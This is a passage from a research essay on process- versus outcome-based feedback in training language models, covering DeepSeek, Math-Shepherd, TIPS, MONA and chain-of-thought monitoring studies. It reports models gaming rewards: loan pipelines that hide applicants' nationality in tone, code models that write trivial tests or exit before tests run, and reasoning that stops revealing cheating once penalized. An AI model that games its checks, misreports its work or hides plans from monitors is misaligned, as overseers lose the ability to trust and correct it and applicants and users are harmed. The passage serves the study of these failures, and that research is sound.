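DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applied equally to learned judges of answers. DeepSeek preferred a fixed rule to a learned judge, and in mathematics simple rules can check answers but not steps written in ordinary language. DeepSeek's choice is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback on steps or on answers is more informative. It is stronger evidence that a learned judge can work well for choosing solutions and still fail in training. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 1,860 attempts, whereas R1-Zero's training went through more than five million solutions,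 with the model adapting to its rewards throughout.

DeepSeek also acknowledged that it had no reliable rule for scoring tasks such as writing. It used learned reward models for these tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It described training on such tasks at scale as an open problem. Ought had wanted process-based feedback for similar tasks.

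DeepSeek did eventually place some constraints on the reasoning. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but a readable chain of thought can still fail to show what led to the answer.

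### Step labels computed from later success

Because human step labels are expensive, many researchers compute them instead. In a method called Math-Shepherd, which *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites as an example of common practice, a model finishes the solution several times from each step, and software checks the answers. With $K$ completions from step $t$, the share that succeed is

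$$v_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\text{completion } k \text{ reaches the right answer}]$$

Developers can use $v_t$ itself as the label, or call a step correct if at least one completion succeeds.

Both versions can mislabel steps. The step "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" contains a false statement, but it counts as correct because nearly every completion that follows it will give the answer 12. The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the model can finish the problem from a sound step only 2% of the time, eight completions will all fail with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so the step will usually count as wrong.

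In reinforcement learning terms, $v_t$ estimates the value of a state when the only reward is for a correct final answer and later rewards are not discounted. It measures how promising the situation is, which depends on the model's abilities as well as on the step. Researchers call a model trained on such labels a process reward model, although the feedback is based on outcomes and is only given at every step. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that a person who rates steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to how they turn out.

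In mathematics this rarely does much harm, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of reaching the right answer. In the iron review, it could defeat the purpose of labeling steps. If developers scored the screening call's verdict on paper 17 by finishing the review several times and averaging the readers' ratings, the readers' liking for striking numbers would affect the label. "Randomized" could then lose its meaning, as it could under end-to-end training, even though each part had its own feedback.

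This approach is hard to avoid for AI agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. The paper also argues that learned judges of steps bring back the gaming that fixed checks of answers had removed. It proposes that software check each step against a declared type of input and output. Such a check is hard to game on the form of a step, but it doesn't test the substance. For example, a screening call that wrongly returns "yes" for a survey would pass, because "yes" is the right type of output.

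### Learning to find mistakes from verdicts alone

Outcome feedback can also teach a model to judge steps without anyone computing labels for them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) turns what Uesato and colleagues had noticed by accident into a training method called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

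They tested it on ProcessBench, where models must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. Training on only about 3,200 labeled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, from 60.3 to 85.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A non-reasoning version of Qwen3 rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When Fan and colleagues instead trained that version on step labels computed from later success, it scored only 61.7.

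The written reasoning seems essential. When the non-reasoning version had to print its labels without reasoning first, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Older methods that learn step scores from outcomes without written reasoning also did badly, scoring at most 45.3 on the same base model even with 197,000 examples.

Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true correctness of the steps, $D$ the true correctness of the whole solution, and $R$ what the judge can tell before it reasons. If its verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

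$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side is the judge's uncertainty at first glance about whether the solution is right, minus a penalty for wrong verdicts, minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were correct. Suppose half the solutions are right, the judge can't tell which at first glance, and 10% of its verdicts are wrong. The first two terms are then 1 and about 0.47. If the steps fully determine whether the solution is right, the last term is zero, and the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If someone who knew which steps were correct would still misjudge one solution in ten, the minimum falls to about 0.06 bits.

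The last term is probably why the method did less for agents. On a benchmark of agents that search and use tools, it raised the share of first errors that models located to between 45% and 49%, an average gain of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail because it never looked for some evidence, and then no step in the record is clearly wrong. The same problem arose with the one-sided questions about iron, where every sub-answer was accurate.

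The inequality also applies only to what the reasoning contains, so the printed labels can still be poor. When an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained, its verdicts on whole solutions kept improving, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut, recognizing that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. They suggest starting from models that already reason well and stopping training once verdicts no longer improve and the reasoning gets shorter. Detecting the decline required a benchmark with known step labels, because the accuracy of the verdicts alone did not reveal it.

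Getting better at finding mistakes also did not help the trained reasoning model much in choosing solutions. When it picked one of eight attempts at each problem, 73.3% of its choices were right, compared with 72.8% before training and a ceiling of 78.1%. Picking from eight attempts puts very little pressure on a judge, so these results do not address DeepSeek's worry about training a solver against one.

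### When a bad step pays

Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step seldom helps a model reach the right answer. In other kinds of tasks, a bad step can be the best way to get a high score. They give the example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which could score higher by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalize such behavior when they detect it, but a slow change in what users want is hard to detect.

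If users instead judge each action when the assistant proposes it, the assistant gets no extra reward for later changing their preferences. In the strictest version, approval must not depend on outcomes at all. Mathematics problems cannot test this protection, because nothing the model writes about face masks will change the answer key. The faulty steps that DeepMind's raters found were mistakes that did not raise any solution's score.

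The mathematical results are therefore good evidence about how much a model can learn from each kind of label and how often it reaches a right answer despite a mistake in its steps. They offer little evidence either way about gaming, the danger that made Ought distrust outcomes. DeepSeek succeeded with feedback on answers in a field where the measure captures almost everything people want, and Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists. To test whether feedback on steps prevents gaming, researchers need a task in which a bad step raises the score and they know the truth independently of the score.

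## A two-step pipeline trained on its final reward

Suppose a bank wants a language model to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The rewriting step, one call to the model, lists the relevant facts and leaves out nationality. The deciding step, a separate call, receives only that list and accepts or rejects the application. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built this pipeline and trained it in two ways. When they rewarded both steps for a good final decision, the lists began to reveal nationality through their tone. This raised the score, unlike the bad steps in the mathematics problems.

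### One teacher, two nationalities

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications by computer. They marked an application for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and for rejection otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these decisions. Finally, they assigned Welsh nationality to every applicant marked for acceptance and English nationality to the rest. In the resulting data, cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time.

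A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The best possible average without nationality is therefore

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

and the best with nationality is 1. A separate model, the monitor, read each list and deducted up to 1 point from the rewriting step's reward for hints about nationality, including indirect ones.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the pipeline scored far above 0.4, although the monitor's average deduction was below 0.002. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The score dropped sharply, so the decisions must have depended on nationality.

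One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the model wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and a stable profession. When it called her English, the model wrote that the same figures left an "extremely low margin" and that someone should check her employment history. In other lists, the model cast doubt on an applicant by citing their missing credit history, though none of the applications included one.

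Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. It is hard to catch here by reading one list at a time. A margin of $355 a year deserves careful thought, so someone who saw only the English teacher's list would find little to object to. They could see the bias only by comparing that list with the one for an otherwise identical Welsh teacher.

The pipeline also meets the strict condition for showing that written reasoning contributed to an answer, because the list is the only information about the applicant that the deciding step receives. The decision did come from the list, but it depended partly on a signal that a reader would mistake for a stylistic choice. This was a possibility with MuZero's hidden states too, and here it happened in plain English.

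Farquhar and colleagues then trained each step only on its own reward. The pipeline now scored about 0.4, the monitor still found almost nothing, and changing an applicant's nationality made no real difference. They ran each kind of training five times and got the same outcome each time for that kind.

### Which rewards reach the rewriting step

Both kinds of training used the same model, applications and rewards. They differed only in whether a later reward could change an earlier step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

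$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where $T$ is the last step. The sum covers all later rewards, so the rewriting step gets credit for a good decision. The alternative is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the scheme that Byrnes discussed with Karnofsky. It favors the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is any immediate reward for the action, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval.

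Myopic optimization trains each action only on the reward for that action, as if the discount factor γ were zero. Non-myopic approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. An agent trained myopically on this approval can still learn to carry out long plans, but only to the extent that the overseer expects each step to help.

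In the loan pipeline, MONA would reward the rewriting step only through the monitor's deduction, a very narrow form of approval, and would give the decision reward to the deciding step alone. Suppose the deciding step has learned to respond to tone. The monitor deducts nothing for either a list with a telling tone or a neutral one, but the telling list leads to a decision worth about 1 point and the neutral list to one worth 0.4 on average. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training favors the telling list by about 0.6 points. MONA gives the rewriting step the same reward for both lists, so training doesn't push it towards the telling one.

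The rewriting step also had its own feedback under ordinary training, but this did not protect it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a step is also trained on later rewards, training favors a process that both looks good and achieves a high final score. In the iron review, a librarian's marks would not ensure that "randomized" was used accurately if readers' ratings also trained the screening step.

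The MONA paper states the difference as a theorem about control incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects, and from there to the rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, such a path runs from the list through the decision to the decision reward, and in a longer task similar paths run through every later state. Under MONA, later rewards do not count for the current action, so the agent has an incentive to control only its action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the approval.

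The proof traces the arrows in the diagram, so the theorem depends on the diagram being accurate. It also covers only what training rewards, and a model might do other things. A model with long-term aims of its own, like the one Byrnes worried about, could still use one step to prepare for another. An action that looks good to the overseer could also happen to set up a later hack, and training would then reinforce it by accident.

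### A code that the deciding step learned to read

Because one model performed both steps, it could have developed a private code in the lists. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the lists to a second model, which had received none of this training and whose settings were fixed. They measured what share of the reward was lost when this second model made the decisions.

Early in ordinary training, only a small share disappeared. The lists evidently worked on a reader with no special knowledge, who would naturally treat a doubtful tone as a reason to reject. The share then grew to roughly half. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the rewriting step had moved to a signal that the trained deciding step could read better and the frozen model could read less well. (Under MONA the share was also about half, but for a harmless reason. The lists were neutral, and the deciding step had learned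 to judge them well.)

This is fairly direct evidence that training on results can move the English passed between two steps away from its ordinary use. It doesn't show how far the change would go with more training. The lists kept their usual four or five points, and people could still recognize the difference in tone when comparing two versions.

### Letting a frozen model judge the list

Freezing the deciding step prevents it from learning a code, but the hidden signal can still return. In an experiment with myopic training, Farquhar and colleagues ran the frozen model on each list, scored its decision, and used the score as approval for the rewriting step. The rewriting step learned to write positively or negatively depending on nationality, because the frozen model already responded to tone.

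This result matters for step labels computed from later success, as in mathematics, because they are also approval based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out such labels for MONA. The result also limits the protection Moonshot gets from keeping its subagents fixed, because an orchestrator could still learn which phrasing changes their outputs.

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

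| Basis for approving a step | What it allows or risks |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help if they finished the task themselves | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts whether the step will help the agent, without seeing what it does next | Any plan whose value the overseer can recognize |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that forecast | Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score |
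| The overseer finishes the task, and the resulting score counts | The step may nudge the overseer towards a bad action |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the consequences count | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, apart from tricks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the score counts | The same as ordinary training |

The main loan and test-writing experiments used approval of the second kind. The frozen model corresponds to the fourth kind, with a model in place of the overseer.

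Prediction markets are the most surprising entry, since a better forecast is normally welcome. A blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, listed them among the acceptable sources of approval. But traders who are paid for correctly forecasting the score have no reason to object when a hidden signal raises it. An overseer who uses a prediction market therefore has to make sure its traders are predicting the right thing.

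David Lindner, who worked on the experiments, discussed this problem with Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP. Filan suggested that an overseer who doesn't foresee that a step will lead to a high score has no special reason to approve it, while one who foresees both the score and the trick behind it will disapprove. The danger arises when the overseer can tell that things will appear to go well but not how. For example, an AI might propose to set up a company and instruct it to maximize profits. The overseer can reasonably predict profits without being able to predict what the company will do to earn them.

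Lindner agreed that approval would fail in such a case, because the overseer is in effect rewarding the final score early. He thought this case unlikely when people approve a step by imagining what would follow, since they would seldom predict the result well but fail to notice how it came about. That seems plausible for a loan application, but it is less reassuring for companies and other organizations, which people routinely judge by their expected results without knowing how they will achieve them.

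### The monitor with its sign reversed

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the rewriting step earned points for mentioning nationality. This changed very little. Under ordinary training, the model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, perhaps because earlier safety training had discouraged open bias. Training therefore had few openly biased outputs to reward, but the model varied the tone often enough for training to reinforce that.

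The accident changes how one should read the experiment. A natural explanation for the hidden signal is that the monitor punished open mentions of nationality and so drove them underground. That could still happen elsewhere, but it was evidently not necessary here. A final reward that favored the use of nationality was enough, together with a habit of not mentioning it. Removing the monitor would therefore not have made the lists honest. (Models can also conceal things within a single call, in their chain of thought.)

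It also shows that the monitor contributed little. Its deductions were close to zero throughout, so under MONA the rewriting step received almost no training signal and probably kept its initial neutral style. The loan experiment is good evidence that training the rewriting step on the decision reward did harm, but much weaker evidence about how well an overseer's approval can teach a step that starts out doing its job badly.

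### Tests that almost any program can pass

Another experiment was a harder test of the approval signal. The model helped define its own standard of success, as it might in research or complex software projects where developers have no independent way to check the result.

The task was to solve short Python problems, with 649 used for training. In one call, the model wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output that a correct program should return. A judge model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not instructed to score how much of the problem they covered. In the next call, the model wrote a program and was rewarded according to the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers used a separate set of good tests to measure how well the programs really worked. Because Gemini 1.5 Flash had already trained a lot on similar problems, they left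 room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer.

Under ordinary training, the model's tests became narrower before its scores showed anything wrong. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word in a text, almost all its tests used single words. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

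A correct sorting program would also have passed those ten tests. But the reward deducted 0.002 points for each character of code, and returning the list unchanged took eight fewer characters than sorting it, which was worth 0.016 points. Lindner told Filan that the deduction was there to stop a different kind of reward hacking, in which the program recognizes each test input and prints the expected output, but it probably encouraged returning the list unchanged.

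Over ten runs of each method, programs from MONA training scored lower on the model's own tests than programs from ordinary training, but did much better on the separate tests. The MONA-trained model's tests for the capitalization problem included whole sentences and single letters, and its program for the sorting problem called Python's sorting function.

Filan questioned why MONA worked here. Ten copies of an easy test are all correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give them full marks. MONA removes the benefit of easy tests in the next step, but this does not reward better ones. Lindner replied that the judge probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the model did not initially tend to write trivial ones. He thought this scoring fairly imitated a human overseer, who may not be able to define good coverage but would find ten identical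 tests odd. The researchers had not tried a judge that scored only correctness.

The comparison between the two methods still holds, because both used the same judge and started from the same model. It is still unclear how good the tests would be with a worse judge, or with a model that began by writing trivial tests. If trivial tests earned the same reward as better ones, MONA would not tend to correct them.

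### Blocking the camera

The pipelines for loans and programs have only two steps. To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy world adapted from a 2015 problem by Stuart Armstrong. In it, an agent pushes two boxes around a grid of 16 squares with a hole in one corner. The designers want one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

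The agent earns 1 point for each box it gets into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the agent loses at most 0.5 points for moving, and getting the second box in always raises its score.

In this world, the researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of moves over which training adds up rewards. MONA corresponds to a horizon of one. They based approval on how well each position would turn out for an agent that already did the task as intended. With this ideal approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera.

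They then added random noise to the approval, to imitate an unreliable overseer. At very short horizons, the agent now often failed to do the task. With a somewhat longer horizon, it performed well again without blocking the camera, even with a lot of noise. In another version, where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent discovered the trick only at even longer horizons. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps its worst trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

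The accident with the monitor raises the doubt that MONA might look safe only because the model's starting habits make it seldom try the hack. To test this in the toy world, Farquhar and colleagues started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned this and did the task properly. So when the approval is good, MONA changes which behavior is rewarded as well as what the agent tries.

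The researchers designed the environments in all three experiments to make reward hacking likely and easy to see. They also built one where reward hacking did not persist. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to do this, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their opening bids, but always went back to normal bidding. Agents trained with MONA also bid normally, so this environment could not show any benefit from MONA. The researchers suspect that their training setup was at fault. Whatever the cause, a model won't necessarily learn to use hidden signals just because the final reward favors them.

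### Tricks that fit inside one step

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program with a special case for every test, a hack that needs no preparation in the earlier call. A chatbot can also hack its reward in a single reply by flattering the user. The synthesis step in the iron review could still learn to make weak evidence sound strong.

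Farquhar and colleagues argue that tricks within one step are usually easier to catch, because a single step gives an agent fewer options, affects the world less, and starts from a situation the overseer still understands. After many steps, the situation may be so unfamiliar that the overseer has to trust the numbers. The researchers call this a pragmatic argument. It depends on each step being small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm, which may severely restrict very capable systems. An overseer who evaluates small steps in a big project also faces the same difficulty as Byrnes's airplane auditor.

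As the theorem implies, the agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. Letting the agent explain why a step is a good idea may help an overseer recognize a clever plan, but it gives the agent a chance to mislead the overseer.

### What gets lost without outcomes

An overseer can approve only actions whose point they can see, so using MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

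That doesn't limit the agent to what its overseer can do. Suppose the approval for an action is the score an expert would expect to reach after it, and the agent chooses the best action at every step. A standard result in reinforcement learning then says that, from any state $s$,

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

The agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. This is because recognizing a good move is easier than finding one. Lindner said he often reads research proposals he would never have thought of and can tell at once that someone should pursue them.

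Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was not convinced that move 37 shows what MONA would lose. Lee did not dismiss the move, and commentators began to understand it fairly quickly. Filan thought some of the openings that Go programs later discovered were better examples, because people often had to play them out for ten moves or so to see why they worked. To measure the loss, he proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgment as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur. Because Go has a perfect measure of success, any shortfall would come from the approval and the short horizon.

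Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. Better monitoring was the easier remedy because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking, and its consequences were limited. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some of them. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to spread. For example, an agent rewarded for profit might learn to compress malicious code so that a scanner doesn't recognize it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to do this unless its overseer thought that compressing the code would help with the task.

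### Approval learned from examples

The ideal approval in the camera experiment came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly, but real overseers will not have such an agent. In the preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried a more realistic substitute. Two simple statistical models learned from examples to predict whether a move belonged to an episode of intended behavior or of camera blocking. The approval for a move was the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

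| | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data the original team released. Heath confirmed what those data contain but did not repeat the long training runs that produced them, so this part is not an independent replication.

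The run with learned approval was new, and its result is hard to interpret. The agent never blocked the camera, but it also seldom pushed a box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that with longer training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have found a weakness in the learned approval and started blocking the camera.

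No larger test of MONA appears to have been published since, so its evidence from language models still comes from two-step pipelines built with a small model from 2024.

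## Reasoning models trained on final results

In the loan experiment, developers could avoid training the rewriting step on the decision reward because the two steps were separate calls. Most reasoning models break a task into steps in a chain of thought within a single call, so a reward for the final answer adjusts the same parameters that produce the reasoning.

Developers still rely on the chain of thought for oversight. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and alerts them if it finds a plan to cheat. How well this works depends on monitorability, the degree to which a reader can predict or detect the first model's behavior from its reasoning. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because reasoning that leaves out some causes of an answer can still reveal a plan.

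### Penalizing bad thoughts

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a reasoning model as it learned to write code that had to pass automatic tests. The model found ways to pass without doing the work, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests had run, and it often wrote these plans in its chain of thought. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

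Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, penalizing reasoning in which it detected an intention to cheat while still rewarding the model for passing the tests. A little of this training improved the model's behavior. With more training, the model stopped mentioning its plans but continued to cheat, and the monitor no longer detected it. The researchers recommended against training a chain of thought to look good. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues (2025) found similar concealment when they penalized particular words. The models replaced the words and kept the same method.

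Feedback on steps can therefore backfire. OpenAI's experiment penalized the model based on how its steps looked but separately rewarded it for passing the tests, even by cheating, so the model scored best by cheating without saying so. A purely process-based method would remove this reason to hide a plan by dropping the reward for passing the tests. But its overseer would then have to recognize good programming steps as well as bad intentions.

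### How judging only the answer changes the reasoning

One response is to let graders see only the final output. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed that feedback on the output can still obfuscate the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

Suppose a model receives a question $q$, writes reasoning $c$ and then an output $o$. It earns $r_{\text{task}}$ for doing the task and $r_{\text{look}}$ for an output that looks acceptable. Standard reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters in the direction

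$$E\big[(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{look}})\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid q)\big] + E\big[(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{look}})\,\nabla\log\pi(o\mid q,c)\big]$$

The first term changes how likely the reasoning is, and the second changes how likely the output is after that reasoning. The grader never reads $c$, but the grader's score appears in the first term. A model that has just written "I will read the answer from the script" is more likely to mention the script in its output. Reasoning that leaves out the script is more often followed by outputs that don't mention it, so training reinforces that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

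Deleting $r_{\text{look}}$ from the first term would stop that, but the second term still adjusts parameters that the model also uses to write its reasoning. If the model learns not to mention the script in outputs, the habit may carry over to everything it writes, an effect called parametric spillover.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a script that checked it. The researchers had altered the correct answer so that the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. They penalized outputs that mentioned the script, and in a separate version used a language model to penalize outputs that discussed reading the script. In both versions, the model kept submitting the right answer, but its reasoning less often mentioned where the answer came from.

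The second experiment used questions whose correct answers were random and included a hint that revealed the answer. When the researchers penalized outputs that mentioned the hint, the smaller Qwen3-4B also mentioned it much less in its reasoning, though it still used the hint.

A third experiment, on factoring polynomials, is weaker evidence of concealment. The researchers penalized the model for writing a certain intermediate expression in its output, and the expression disappeared from its reasoning too. A reader pointed out that the model had then simply stopped doing what the penalty targeted. The researchers agreed that the model's reasoning had changed greatly but that the model was not hiding it.

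These results come from small models and tasks designed to make the effect visible. Drori and colleagues also note that the model could succeed without writing the missing reasoning. Earlier work had found that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write down to complete a task. A model that reads an answer from a file needs to write little reasoning, but a long sabotage plan may be harder to carry out without written reasoning.

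### Separating the reasoning from the answer again

To address conditional spillover, Drori and colleagues used reward targeting, which deletes $r_{\text{look}}$ from the first term. To address parametric spillover, they used two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output. The two-model setup is a version of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization.

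In the puzzle experiment, the two remedies together removed the spillover completely and kept the task reward high. With the polynomials, they restored most of the missing expression. They failed on the questions with hints, where the training reward was close to zero, although the model's reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without any penalty. On these questions, either remedy alone kept the hint visible but lowered the reward somewhat. The results are averages over ten runs.

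Using two models restores a small pipeline of separately trained parts, one passing readable text to the other, but it does not restore process-based feedback, because the mind still learns from whether the face succeeds at the task. Reward targeting resembles MONA, but it prevents only the reward for looking acceptable from changing the reasoning, whereas MONA blocks every later reward. Neither remedy would help much if $r_{\text{task}}$ itself rewarded the wrong behavior.

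### Reasoning about one task while doing another

Yan and Hewitt, writing in October 2026, tested just that case. They used no monitor and no penalty for looking bad during training. They only gave models a flawed reward, on three tasks:

| Task in the prompt | What the flawed reward paid for |
|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two responses that people liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model | Strongly preferring the Gemini response |
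| Write a program that passes all the tests | Passing some of the tests but not all |

For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on a reward that matched the prompt. The models were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and two open models from OpenAI, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the intended task and the chain of thought, but not the output. It judged whether the model was pursuing some aim other than the intended task.

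Models trained on the flawed rewards cheated in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. A model might reason mainly about how to stay within the word limit, then write three times the permitted length. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code." The monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for mistakes.

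A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna did somewhat better than the older GPT-4.1 mini on the word limit and the programs, but it caught no more of the bias towards Gemini, which the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning.

This training did not reward concealment. The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, and training reinforced that reasoning whenever a rewarded output followed it. Baker and colleagues had found models stating their cheating openly in their reasoning much more often, perhaps because passing tests without writing the program took some planning. A model can exceed a word limit or prefer Gemini without planning to.

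Real flaws in rewards are usually less perverse than rewarding programs only when they fail a test. To see whether the contradiction with the prompt caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers. Monitoring became worse for two models and better for the third, so the problem can occur without an explicit contradiction. A monitor that also saw the outputs could have counted the words, but it would have needed many examples to notice a preference for Gemini.

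A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behavior during training, may also affect whether the model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses. The models learned to exploit them anyway in two training runs, one with a KL penalty and one without. The model's reasoning matched its actions only in the run without the penalty. The penalty may have preserved the original model's innocent reasoning while the reward changed the outputs, but two runs are too few to establish this.

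### Teaching a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, needs no prior knowledge of the flaw:

1. During an ordinary training run, the developers save outputs and their rewards at regular intervals for 50 questions kept apart from training.
2. Another model compares outputs that earned different rewards on the same questions and writes eight guesses about what the reward favors.
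3. The developers add each guess to the prompt of the original, untrained model. They keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. They restart training with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the samples. When they update the model, they leave the description out, so it learns to bring up the description in its reasoning without being given it.

The monitor flagged 85% of the cheating, up from 18%. The reasoning now contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution." The models still cheated in 79% of outputs, because the method keeps the flawed reward and is meant only to make its effects visible.

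False alarms also became more common. To account for them, one of Yan and Hewitt's scores multiplies the share of outputs flagged from the wrongly rewarded model by the share left unflagged from the correctly rewarded one. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. After the new training, it averaged about 0.82 for programming but only 0.27 for comparing responses. In the comparison task, the correctly trained models learned to write that they should give nearly equal scores regardless of quality. Their reward favored this, but the monitor flagged it as cheating.

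A model could learn to recite a description without using it, so Yan and Hewitt also gave the reasoning to an untrained model and had that model write the output. In programming, the untrained model cheated 28 percentage points more often when given reasoning from the new method than when given reasoning from ordinary training. On the word limit, there was almost no difference. The stated aim can evidently influence the output, but a higher detection rate alone does not prove that it did.

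The description may be most useful before the second run begins. A developer who reads that the reward favors Gemini regardless of quality can fix the reward. Restarting training with the same flawed reward makes more sense when the developer suspects a problem but cannot tell from the description what is wrong, or has no better reward to use.

### Restoring monitorability by further training

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Their training rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that the prompt doesn't. It uses no monitor and no labels for bad behavior.

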